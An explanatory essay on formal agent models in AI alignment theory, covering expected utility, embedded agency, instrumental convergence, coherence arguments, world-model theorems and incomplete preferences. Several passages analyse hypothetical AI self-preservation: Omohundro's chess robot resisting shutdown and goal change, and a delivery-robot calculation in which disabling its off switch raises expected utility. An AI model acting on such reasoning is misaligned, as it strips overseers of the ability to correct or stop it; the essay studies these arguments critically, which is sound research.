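# Formal models of unified agents in AI alignment research

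## What it means to model an AI system as one agent

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of its theory borrows a model from economics, in which a single decision-maker has one set of beliefs about the world and one consistent set of preferences, and chooses the action that best satisfies those preferences given those beliefs. Alignment researchers have used this model mainly to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet. Whether it also fits existing systems is a separate and difficult question.

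### Beliefs, preferences and choices

In this literature, an agent is a system that a researcher treats as choosing actions based on its beliefs and preferences. The definition does not require the system to be conscious, or even its beliefs to have an identifiable location inside it. A unified agent is a system modelled as having one set of beliefs, one set of preferences and one process for choosing actions.

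The standard way to make this exact is to assign each possible outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximizer picks the option with the highest expected utility.

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town. Delivery on time has utility 1, late delivery 0.7, and no delivery 0. The long road always gets the parcel there late. The short road gets it there on time unless the bridge is closed, in which case the parcel never arrives. If the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the bridge is open, the short road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This is higher than the long road's 0.7, so the robot takes the short road. At 60%, the short road's expected utility is only 0.6, so the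 robot would take the long road. Its preferences are the same in both cases, and only its belief about the bridge differs.

Suppose the robot can check a traffic camera first, and that the delay takes 0.05 off the utility of any delivery. The best plan is to check the camera, then take the short road if the bridge is open and the long road if it is closed. This plan has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89. Such a plan is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney draws such problems as trees, in which some branchings represent choices and others represent chance. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every choice point, and therefore the probability of each final outcome. The maximizer adopts a strategy with the highest average utility.

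Tarsney concedes that this is a substantive assumption about how an agent pursues its ends. The model is general because it allows any ranking of outcomes, whatever the agent's ends are. Economists have also proved that preferences satisfying a short list of axioms can always be represented in this form.

Five assumptions come bundled with the phrase "unified agent":

1. A fixed boundary separates the agent from everything else, so that there is always an answer to the question of what it did and what merely happened to it.
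2. It has one set of beliefs. No part of the system acts on a probability that another part rejects.
3. One preference ordering covers all the outcomes.
4. One process of choice turns those beliefs and preferences into action. In Tarsney's model the agent ranks the futures open to it in the same way whatever the alternatives on offer and whatever it chose earlier.
5. Its goals persist over time.

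The parts of a system can share beliefs without sharing preferences, or the reverse. The members of a committee, for example, may agree on every fact and still want different things. If a robot's route planner optimised only for speed and its battery manager only for charge, each would be a subagent, meaning a part of an agent that a researcher models as having its own beliefs and preferences. The robot's behaviour would then depend on how conflicts between the two were resolved.

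The first assumption is hard to apply to language models, the systems most people now mean by AI, because it is unclear what counts as the agent. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers from about 2022 trained these models further on human feedback, which made them useful assistants, and from 2024 used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach them to reason. The model alone retains nothing between requests, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for a larger arrangement in which a program calls the model repeatedly. The program supplies an objective and a record of events so far, the model replies with a next step, such as a command to run, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.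 Two such loops can run on one model with opposite instructions, and a single loop can switch models halfway through a task. Anyone who wants to apply the unified model must first choose where to draw the agent's boundary, and that choice may decide whether the other four assumptions hold.

### Alexei and Emmy

The boundary is a problem for theory too. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) explain why with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pictures. He is clever enough to model the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game.

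Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she is trying to change. Her decision is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to say that another would have been worse. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She can also alter herself, for better or worse, and her parts can work against each other.

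Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. Agents like Emmy are embedded, and they raise four problems:

- Decision theory asks how an agent should compare its possible actions when its own choice is part of the world it is reasoning about.
- The problem of embedded world-models is how to reason well with a picture of the world that has to fit inside the agent, and that therefore leaves the true world out of the hypotheses it considers.
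- Robust delegation concerns how an agent can pass its goals to a more intelligent successor, which may be its own improved self.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts from fighting the whole, as when an agent that wants to save the world creates a subagent to raise money, and the subagent proposes plans that raise a great deal of money and destroy the world.

The four overlap. For instance, an agent can improve itself only because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it harder to separate its actions from events elsewhere. Alexei meets the five assumptions by construction, but a theory would have to explain each of them for Emmy.

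### Reasons for studying an idealized agent

The machines that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists three ways to predict how such a machine would behave. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, researchers can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it is a copy of a human mind, it may inherit human motives. If neither holds, researchers can still ask which actions would help an agent achieve almost any goal. The third method requires no knowledge of the machine's internals, and it should work better for more intelligent machines because they are more likely to recognize what their goals require.

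Modelling an AI system as an ideal agent also helps researchers identify which failures will last. An ideal agent has none of the flaws that engineers can remove by making a system more capable, such as a robot's clumsiness. Any failure in the model must therefore come from the agent's goal or the structure of its situation, and more capability alone will not fix it. AIXI Labs, a research organisation founded in 2026, gives a similar reason for studying the most general agents it can define. It argues that conclusions that hold for these agents, and that experiments then confirm on present systems, are more likely to hold for later ones.

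The leader of the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where *Embedded Agency* originated, made a more modest case for this work in a comment under the online post *Embedded Agents*, comparing it to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Most alignment researchers start with a plan for a safe system and fix its faults, while this team tried to build up understanding until the problem looked easier. Such work helps mainly if there is plenty of time, but it should also hold up through large changes in how people build AI.

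### The argument about instrumental goals

The most influential argument to come from this way of thinking is that agents with very different goals would behave alike in some dangerous respects. Steve Omohundro (2008) set it out in a paper on "basic AI drives", and the transcript of his short *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) has the plainest version. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It will win fewer games if somebody changes its goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal. More computing power, energy and matter would help it win, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others to get them. Omohundro thought the same pressures would act on the system whether engineers built it from neural networks or theorem provers.

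If there is a 10% chance that someone switches the delivery robot off before it sets out, its best policy is worth 0.9 × 0.89, or about 0.80. Disabling the switch brings its value back to 0.89. The comparison comes out the same way if the robot's task is playing chess instead of delivering parcels.

Bostrom turned the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an intelligent machine won't necessarily have kind aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom and Omohundro both allowed exceptions. An agent might rewrite its own goals to make a promise or threat credible to others, or to free the storage taken up by goals it never expects to use.

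The argument is weakest where it infers that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent reach its goals. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad does not rob banks, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The robot example partly supports Thorstad's distinction. If the robot's utility function subtracts 0.1 for disabling the switch, disabling it is worth 0.79, less than the 0.80 for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 20%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.71, and the robot disables it. How much protection a competing value offers depends on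 its weight relative to what is at stake, and neither side can determine that weight from the model.

Formal work has narrowed the disagreement somewhat. Tarsney models ignorance of an agent's goals as a randomly drawn utility function and asks what most such functions favour. By this test, power is a convergent goal. But in many situations the agent's options cannot all be ranked by power, and the result then predicts nothing. It predicts more when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. J. Dmitri Gallow also applied decision theory to the convergence thesis and, by Tarsney's account, accepts it for some instrumental goals but not for power-seeking. All of this work assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Thorstad notes in passing that real systems may not, and Tarsney doubts the usual argument that sufficiently optimized systems must. If a system's preferences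 shift with context, or its parts work toward different goals, the argument for convergence is weaker even before the question of power is considered.

### The dispute over confusion

Researchers in this tradition often justify their approach by saying "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay advanced AI until the mathematics is better developed. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by a participant in the field, questions this claim. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents, and the essay gives a probability of about 65% that "confusion" is simply the wrong word. Agency may be like life, which has some general principles and many mechanisms. On this view, researchers should name the specific things they do not understand, such as what it takes for one system to reliably accept correction from another.

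A commenter replied that the slogan means something more definite, namely that the ruling theory, expected utility maximization, has specific anomalies and limitations. The commenter saw these as clues to a better theory, just as anomalies in physics once led to a new account of space and time. The essay's author answered that expected utility maximization works well for ideal agents, and that nobody has shown there must be an equally clean theory for agents with limited memory and computing time. Another participant objected that biologists before Darwin could have defended the state of their subject in much the same way.

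The exchange doesn't settle whether an elegant theory of limited agents exists, and the two sides seem to have started with different expectations about it. This may matter less than it appears for justifying the research. The author grants that the concepts needed for alignment are missing, and Emmy's four problems are the kind of anomalies the commenter had in mind. That is reason enough to work on the problems, but a much weaker reason to believe they are the main obstacle to safe AI.

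### Who does the work

The programme began at MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI says it focused on agent foundations from 2013 and gave priority to more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it had worked mainly on policy and public communication since 2023 because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to succeed in time. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results soon enough. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI promoted a running commentary on AI news for general readers.

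Smaller groups continued the research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names Demski, Alex Altair and Sam Eisenstat among those working on agent foundations. It estimates that between one and ten full-time staff work on how a self-modifying system could keep its goals, three work on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents, and more than 500 do the everyday work of adjusting models' outputs at the large companies. The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the difference in scale is far larger than any likely error.

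*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for the third conference in a series, scheduled for 2 to 6 March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The organiser, Iliad, planned for about 35 participants, and the topics included decision theory, learning theory, causality and world-models.

AIXI Labs, whose funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, wants to apply results about ideal agents to agents built on language models. A commenter on its announcement doubted that the results would carry over. The commenter argued that defining a series of learning agents that approaches AIXI doesn't show that the systems companies train are approaching it too, because companies use reward to shape behaviour, while AIXI is defined to maximize reward. The organisation itself lists how closely real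 agents converge on AIXI as an open question. One of its researchers, Cole Wyeth, is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards more direct safety work, partly because predictions based on an earlier view of the limits of language models had turned out poorly.

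## What the coherence arguments prove

The argument about instrumental goals assumes that an AI system will maximize expected utility. Alignment researchers have often defended this assumption with coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent whose choices do not maximize expected utility will defeat its own purposes. Their mathematics starts with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

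### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one entry. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X, so that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. An agent has coherent preferences if they satisfy four axioms:

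1. **Completeness.** For all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. **Independence.** If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both options does not change which one the agent prefers.
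4. **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. However bad Z is, the agent will give up Y for a shot at X if the risk of Z is small enough. However good X is, a small enough chance of it will not tempt the agent away from Y.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under X as under Y.

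The delivery robot shows why, since it prefers on-time delivery to late delivery, and late delivery to none. The axioms imply that some gamble between on-time delivery and no delivery is as good to the robot as certain late delivery. If that gamble has a 70% chance of on-time delivery, late delivery gets a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us replace late delivery with this gamble in any larger lottery. A plan with a 50% chance of on-time delivery, a 40% chance of late delivery and a 10% chance of none therefore becomes a gamble with a 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78 chance of on-time delivery, and no delivery otherwise. Every plan reduces to a gamble of this kind, and its chance of on-time delivery is the plan's expected utility, so the robot prefers the plan with the highest expected utility.

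The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each would not change any of the robot's choices. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Above all, it describes agents that already satisfy the axioms and gives no reason why an agent should satisfy them.

### From money pumps to a prediction about AI

The usual reason given for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose resources and gain nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. Starting with A, it pays $1 to exchange A for C, another $1 to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It has A again but is $3 poorer, and it is willing to repeat the same trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. Such losses can occur even without a cunning trader. In Omohundro's version, someone with circular preferences among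 San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) extends the argument from circular preferences to quantities. In one example, a hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, then moving the money would save more people. An administrator who makes every such improvement will behave as if every life had the same price in dollars, apart from complications when an option is too large for the remaining budget. This holds even if the administrator finds such a price repugnant and never works one out. Yudkowsky treats probabilities similarly, as the weights an agent must give to uncertain outcomes to avoid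 waste.

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both applied this reasoning to machines. The first premise is that any agent that does not behave like an expected utility maximizer will, in at least some situation, follow a dominated strategy, giving up something it cares about for nothing in return. The second is that sufficiently capable systems will not follow dominated strategies. If both hold, such systems will behave like expected utility maximizers, and it takes little further argument to conclude that they will try to preserve themselves and acquire resources.

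### What the cited theorems establish

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, rejects the first premise. Alignment writers had attributed this premise to a family of theorems for about fifteen years, but Thornley examined the theorems and found that none of them states or implies it.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not refer to losses or dominated strategies. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which has a similar form but derives the agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences.

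Dutch book arguments show that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. It has then spent $1.30 and will get back $1 whichever way the coin lands. A second version of the argument applies to how beliefs change with evidence. These arguments constrain only beliefs, so an agent whose probabilities are coherent can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

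The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise. It concerns policies, and it connects being undominated with maximizing expected utility under some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. Suppose an agent can stake $1 on heads, stake $1 on tails, or pass, and a winning stake returns $3. Neither bet alone dominates passing, because each loses $1 if the coin lands the other way. Yet whatever probability the agent gives to heads, one of the bets has a higher expected value than passing. The theorem still holds in this case because the agent may randomize. Choosing between the two bets with equal probability gains 50 cents on average whichever way the coin lands, so it dominates passing.

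Under this theorem, unlike the others, an agent that avoids waste maximizes expected utility. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. As Thornley points out, these are two of the properties that the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

Money pumps might fill the gap, and in 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book that uses them to defend all four axioms. But the book's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so much of the defence depends on that axiom. The argument for continuity is also weaker because it shows only that an agent might pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which may be unwise but is not a guaranteed loss. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can escape every money pump by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already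 turned down.

Some readers thought the title of Thornley's essay was absurd. One commented that by the same standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since people can dispute their assumptions too. Thornley replied that anyone may call the results coherence theorems, but the premise is still false. This seems right, since the label doesn't affect whether a capable AI system must satisfy the axioms.

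John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, gave a more substantial reply. He thinks some of Thornley's arguments are slightly off but accepts a similar claim, that the classic theorems assume properties a powerful agent would not obviously have. The theorems do support the claim that if a system does not waste some resource, such as money or energy, its trade-offs among other things must fit a consistent set of relative values. For example, a bacterium searching for food has to use energy efficiently, so the theorems imply predictions about its behaviour that a biologist could check.

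Wentworth also takes it as a clue that so many results reach the same mathematical structure from such different assumptions, and suspects that the real coherence theorem is still undiscovered. Such a theorem would need a definition of a powerful agent that does not assume the conclusion. One candidate is a system that pushes distant parts of the world into a small number of states. This is a reasonable research programme, but an argument about AI risk can't rely on the theorem until somebody has proved it.

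### Whether capable systems avoid waste

The second premise is more plausible, but the evidence doesn't fully support it either. Suppose a company board has three members who decide by majority vote. The first ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, although each member's preferences are consistent. Boards like this run companies in highly competitive markets. Either nobody is in a position to exploit their cyclic preferences, or the benefits of majority voting outweigh the risk.

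AI developers could face the same trade-off. Removing an inconsistency helps only if the system is likely to encounter a situation where it matters, and people who want to cheat a machine can lie to it instead of constructing a money pump. Consistency also takes computing power, because the system would have to compare an enormous number of possibilities.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. It argues that we may as well think of a machine much more intelligent than us as coherent, because we will not be able to spot the failures that remain. This is a stronger reason to doubt that we could easily defeat such a machine than to expect that we can find a utility function that predicts its behaviour.

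An agent that already has a utility for each outcome can be slightly inefficient and still approximately maximize expected utility. Suppose no alternative policy would improve on the agent's own by more than some small amount in every circumstance. If the agent can randomize, then under some assignment of probabilities its policy falls short of the maximum expected utility by no more than that amount. This result still assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

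### The objection that any behaviour maximizes something

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion might not rule out any behaviour. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of events. For example, a robot that only twitches could have a utility function that gives each history one point for every moment at which the robot follows its policy, and nothing from the first departure onwards. No other policy can score higher, so the robot is a perfect expected utility maximizer, though we have no reason to expect it to seize power. The same construction works for the victim of the money pump, who may value a history in which the swaps took place.

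Shah also makes the point by considering a world without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything exactly. The independence and continuity axioms play no role there, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem reduces to little more than the claim that the system ranks its options consistently. Shah argues that if the case for catastrophic risk is sound, it should also be sound in that world, but a consistent ranking can't be enough to imply that a machine will harm anyone.

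The usual reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If only future states of the world count, the money pump's victim can't value the swaps for their own sake. It ends up in the same state as before but with $3 less, which is a real loss. Wentworth's resources serve a similar purpose. If a system wants more energy, whether for its own sake or to get other things, its preferences can't explain all the energy it wastes. Defenders of the coherence argument add that training will impose such a restriction, because developers grade a system on the results of its actions and would give poor grades to one that ran in circles.

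This reply works, but it changes the argument, because the claim that an AI system will care mainly about outcomes now rests on facts about training and on what customers want machines to do. Shah does not deny that such facts may lead people to build goal-directed systems, and objects only to presenting the conclusion as a consequence of the theorems. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers Shah by defending a weaker claim, that agents are under pressure to become coherent. An agent that notices that its inconsistencies make it lose something it cares about has a reason to remove them. How far this pressure changes an agent depends on what it cared about to begin with, and a system with no concern for outcomes has no such reason to stop twitching.

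In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether expected utility theory is a good standard for people or machines. They argue that a rational agent need not meet it, since some human values may be impossible to measure on a common scale. The theory also sets no limits on which preferences are acceptable, so a sadist with consistent preferences satisfies it. They propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences as fully as possible. Their critique is not a prediction of how future systems will behave, but if it is correct, developers have one less reason to build expected utility maximizers on purpose.

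### What competence implies about an agent's beliefs

Coherence arguments start from constraints on preferences and try to work towards a description of capable agents, while a newer line of work starts from capability. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The proof imposes no axioms of rationality on the agent and requires only that the agent succeed often enough, which an experimenter can measure.

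The theorem assumes the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states and offers at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the current state in full, and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.
- The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the depot and then the bridge, or a choice between several such sequences.
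- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could achieve. A perfect agent has a δ of 0, and a δ of 1 guarantees nothing.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. An observer who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

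|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to make the agent bet. Suppose the bridge has an 80% chance of being open each time the delivery robot drives to it. The observer gives the robot a choice of two goals: over ten trips, find the bridge open at most r times, or find it open more than r times. The two goals require different first moves, so the robot's first move shows which it considers more likely to succeed. When r is 7, a perfect robot chooses "more than 7", which has a 68% chance. When r is 8, it switches to "at most 8", which has a 62% chance. The observer can infer from this switch that the bridge is open between about 74% and 84% of the time. More trips would narrow the range.

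An agent that often fails can still give an accurate estimate if its guarantee covers long enough goals. For a true probability of 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps gives an error of at most 0.06. An agent that guarantees only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same accuracy if its guarantee covers goals of up to 901 steps. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, however, the first agent's maximum error is almost 0.005, about five times the probability. A competent agent may therefore encode very little information about unlikely disasters.

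The result also fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent is perfect only at immediate goals, an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its policy. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Coherence arguments have a similar limit, since consistency requirements barely constrain an agent that cares only about what it is doing at the moment.

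Real agents tend to be good at some long tasks and very bad at others, which violates the fourth assumption. The researchers therefore tested a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the bound suggests. This result is encouraging, but 20 states is a very small world. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a model.

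Savage's theorem also attributes beliefs about the world to an agent, but in a much weaker sense. It fits beliefs and utilities to the agent's choices, and those beliefs need not match anything in the environment. Such a fit exists even for an agent that acts purely at random. The newer theorem recovers the environment's real probabilities, to within the stated error. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information a model would, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans.

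The theorem also doesn't show what the agent wants. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and goal inference derives a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues derive the model from the policy and the goals, so the goals have to come from outside. Their agent pursues whichever goal it is given, much as a route planner finds the way to any address. An agent that had a single fixed goal and ignored all others would fail the competence test. The theorem therefore offers some support for the unified model's account of beliefs, at least for agents that can carry out long plans. It leaves open whether such an agent has one preference ordering of its own, or any goal that lasts from one task to the next.

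## Incomplete preferences and the committee model

Completeness does more than any of the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to make an agent a single agent. Unlike an agent that violates only independence, an agent that violates completeness cannot rank every option against every other, and it starts to look like a group whose members agree about some comparisons and disagree about the rest. Nau formalized this resemblance in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) by removing completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms describe an agent that has a set of expected utilities instead of one, and that prefers one option to another only if the utilities in the set agree.

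### Gaps in a ranking

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. For example, someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. A small improvement may not create a preference when there is a preferential gap. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg.

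In the standard example, A+ is a slightly better version of A, and the agent has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, but A+ must have a higher utility than A.

If an agent picks B over A+ once, an observer can't tell whether it prefers B, is indifferent or has a preferential gap. This weakens a defence people sometimes give of completeness, that everyone chooses something in the end. Decision theorists have worried about completeness since Savage, according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), and several have denied that rationality requires it. An agent may leave a comparison unresolved because it has no time to work it out or knows too little about the options.

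### The money pump and the rule that blocks it

Suppose the agent starts with A+. It has no preference between A+ and B, so it may swap A+ for B. It has no preference between B and A either, so it may then swap B for A and end up with A when it could have kept A+.

This money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, is weaker than the one for circular preferences because the agent might make both swaps but could refuse either one without acting against any preference. Thornley's rule against taking anything worse than an option already turned down prevents this, since an agent that has given up A+ for B will then refuse A.

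The rule could force the agent to act against its preferences later only if everything still on offer were worse than something it had passed up. An agent that knows which offers are coming, has transitive preferences and reasons backwards from the last choice would have foreseen this and taken the better option earlier.

A drawback of the rule is that it makes the agent's choices depend on its past. If two agents with the same preferences both hold B and are offered A, the one that gave up A+ must refuse, while the one that started with B may accept. Some philosophers, including Gustafsson, think it is irrational for a preference to depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know whether a machine can follow such a rule, and it clearly can. That seems a good answer for someone building the machine, but the rule makes the machine harder to predict, because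 doing so requires knowing its history as well as its preferences and present options.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turned the idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first rules out any available plan that it likes less than another. It may then pick any remaining plan that was not already worse than one of the others at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when the outcomes of its choices are uncertain. The proofs don't require transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference.

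This rule requires foresight, since the agent has to compare whole plans. When unforeseen options turn up, the rule can also narrow the agent's preferential gaps. Suppose the agent turned down A+ for B without knowing that it would later be offered A. From then on it will always keep B, as if it preferred B to A. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves a limit on it for decision trees without chance events. If the options fall into classes, with every option ranked against all the others in its class and none outside it, the agent stays free to choose between the best options of the different classes. Here the classes are {A, A+} and {B}, so the agent never has to treat A+ as better than B or B as better than A+, however many choices it faces.

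### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth came to incomplete preferences from economics, by asking what utility function the world's financial markets might have. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that they have none, although a coherence argument would suggest that they do because they are hard to exploit. A market of utility maximizers resembles a committee in which every member has a veto, and such a committee can avoid exploitation without maximizing a utility function of its own.

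Take a committee of two, with these utilities:

| Option | First member | Second member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A+ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the committee holds A, it will accept A+, because both members gain, but refuse B, because the first member would lose 2. It will still refuse B once it holds A+, for the same reason. A committee that starts with B will keep it, because the second member vetoes both A and A+. If both committees are offered A+ and B, the first ends with A+ and the second with B, so an observer has to know which option a committee started with to predict which one it will end with.

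Nobody can pump money out of the committee, because it accepts only swaps that make both members better off, so no series of swaps can leave either member worse off. Unlike Thornley's agent, the committee doesn't need to remember anything, because it never swaps A+ for B. Wentworth also claimed that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as such a committee. If so, subagents would be a natural replacement for the single maximizer in theories of agency.

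When there is a preferential gap, a committee keeps what it has because its members have no unanimous preference, whereas Thornley's agent picks at random. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo for the committee to keep.

### The case for a contract

Wentworth later changed position, after Nate Soares pointed out that the members could make agreements. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument. Suppose the committee will receive offers of two kinds, both equally likely. One gives the first member +3 and the second −1, and the other gives them −1 and +3. With vetoes, the committee refuses every offer and each member gets nothing. If they agree in advance to accept everything, each member gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1 per offer on average. The committee now behaves like one agent maximizing the sum of the two utilities, since both offers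 add 2 to it. (Strictly, its behaviour fits any weighting in which neither member counts three times as much as the other or more.)

The same method works on the committee in the table. The first member promises not to veto swaps from A to B, and the second promises not to veto swaps from B to A+. If both kinds of swap happen equally often, the committee holds B as often as before, but it sometimes holds A+ when it would have held A. Each member gains 1 whenever this happens. The committee now has a complete ranking, A+ over B over A, which is the order of the sums. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with such a gap in its preferences has a reason to fill it, by contract, commitment or self-modification, and that this process stops only when the agent has become a utility maximizer.

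Whether both members sign depends on how often the offers favour each of them. If 80% of the offers favour the first member, the second member loses 0.2 per offer on average and won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell would have the members draw lots when they sign to decide which offers the contract covers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it covers both kinds of offer and a 50% chance that it covers only those that favour the second member. The first member then expects to gain 1 per offer and the second 0.2, so both sign.

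Drawing lots does not help if the members disagree about which offers are likely. If each believes that 80% of the offers will favour the other, each expects to lose from a contract that covers every offer, and no draw of lots can make both expect a gain. *Why Not Subagents?* concedes this problem and suggests that bets or insurance might solve it. However, even if the members bet against each other, the committee still lacks the single set of beliefs that a unified agent is supposed to have.

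The contract must also be binding. Once the first member has gained 3, the next offer may leave that member 1 worse off, and the member will veto it if it still can. Courts can enforce such a contract between traders. Inside one machine, the agent would have to stick to its plan or rewrite itself, or its designers or training would have to complete its preferences beforehand. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists deny that real markets behave like one agent, and reply that if the economists are right, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. That may be true, but the contracts may also cost more to write and enforce than they would bring in.

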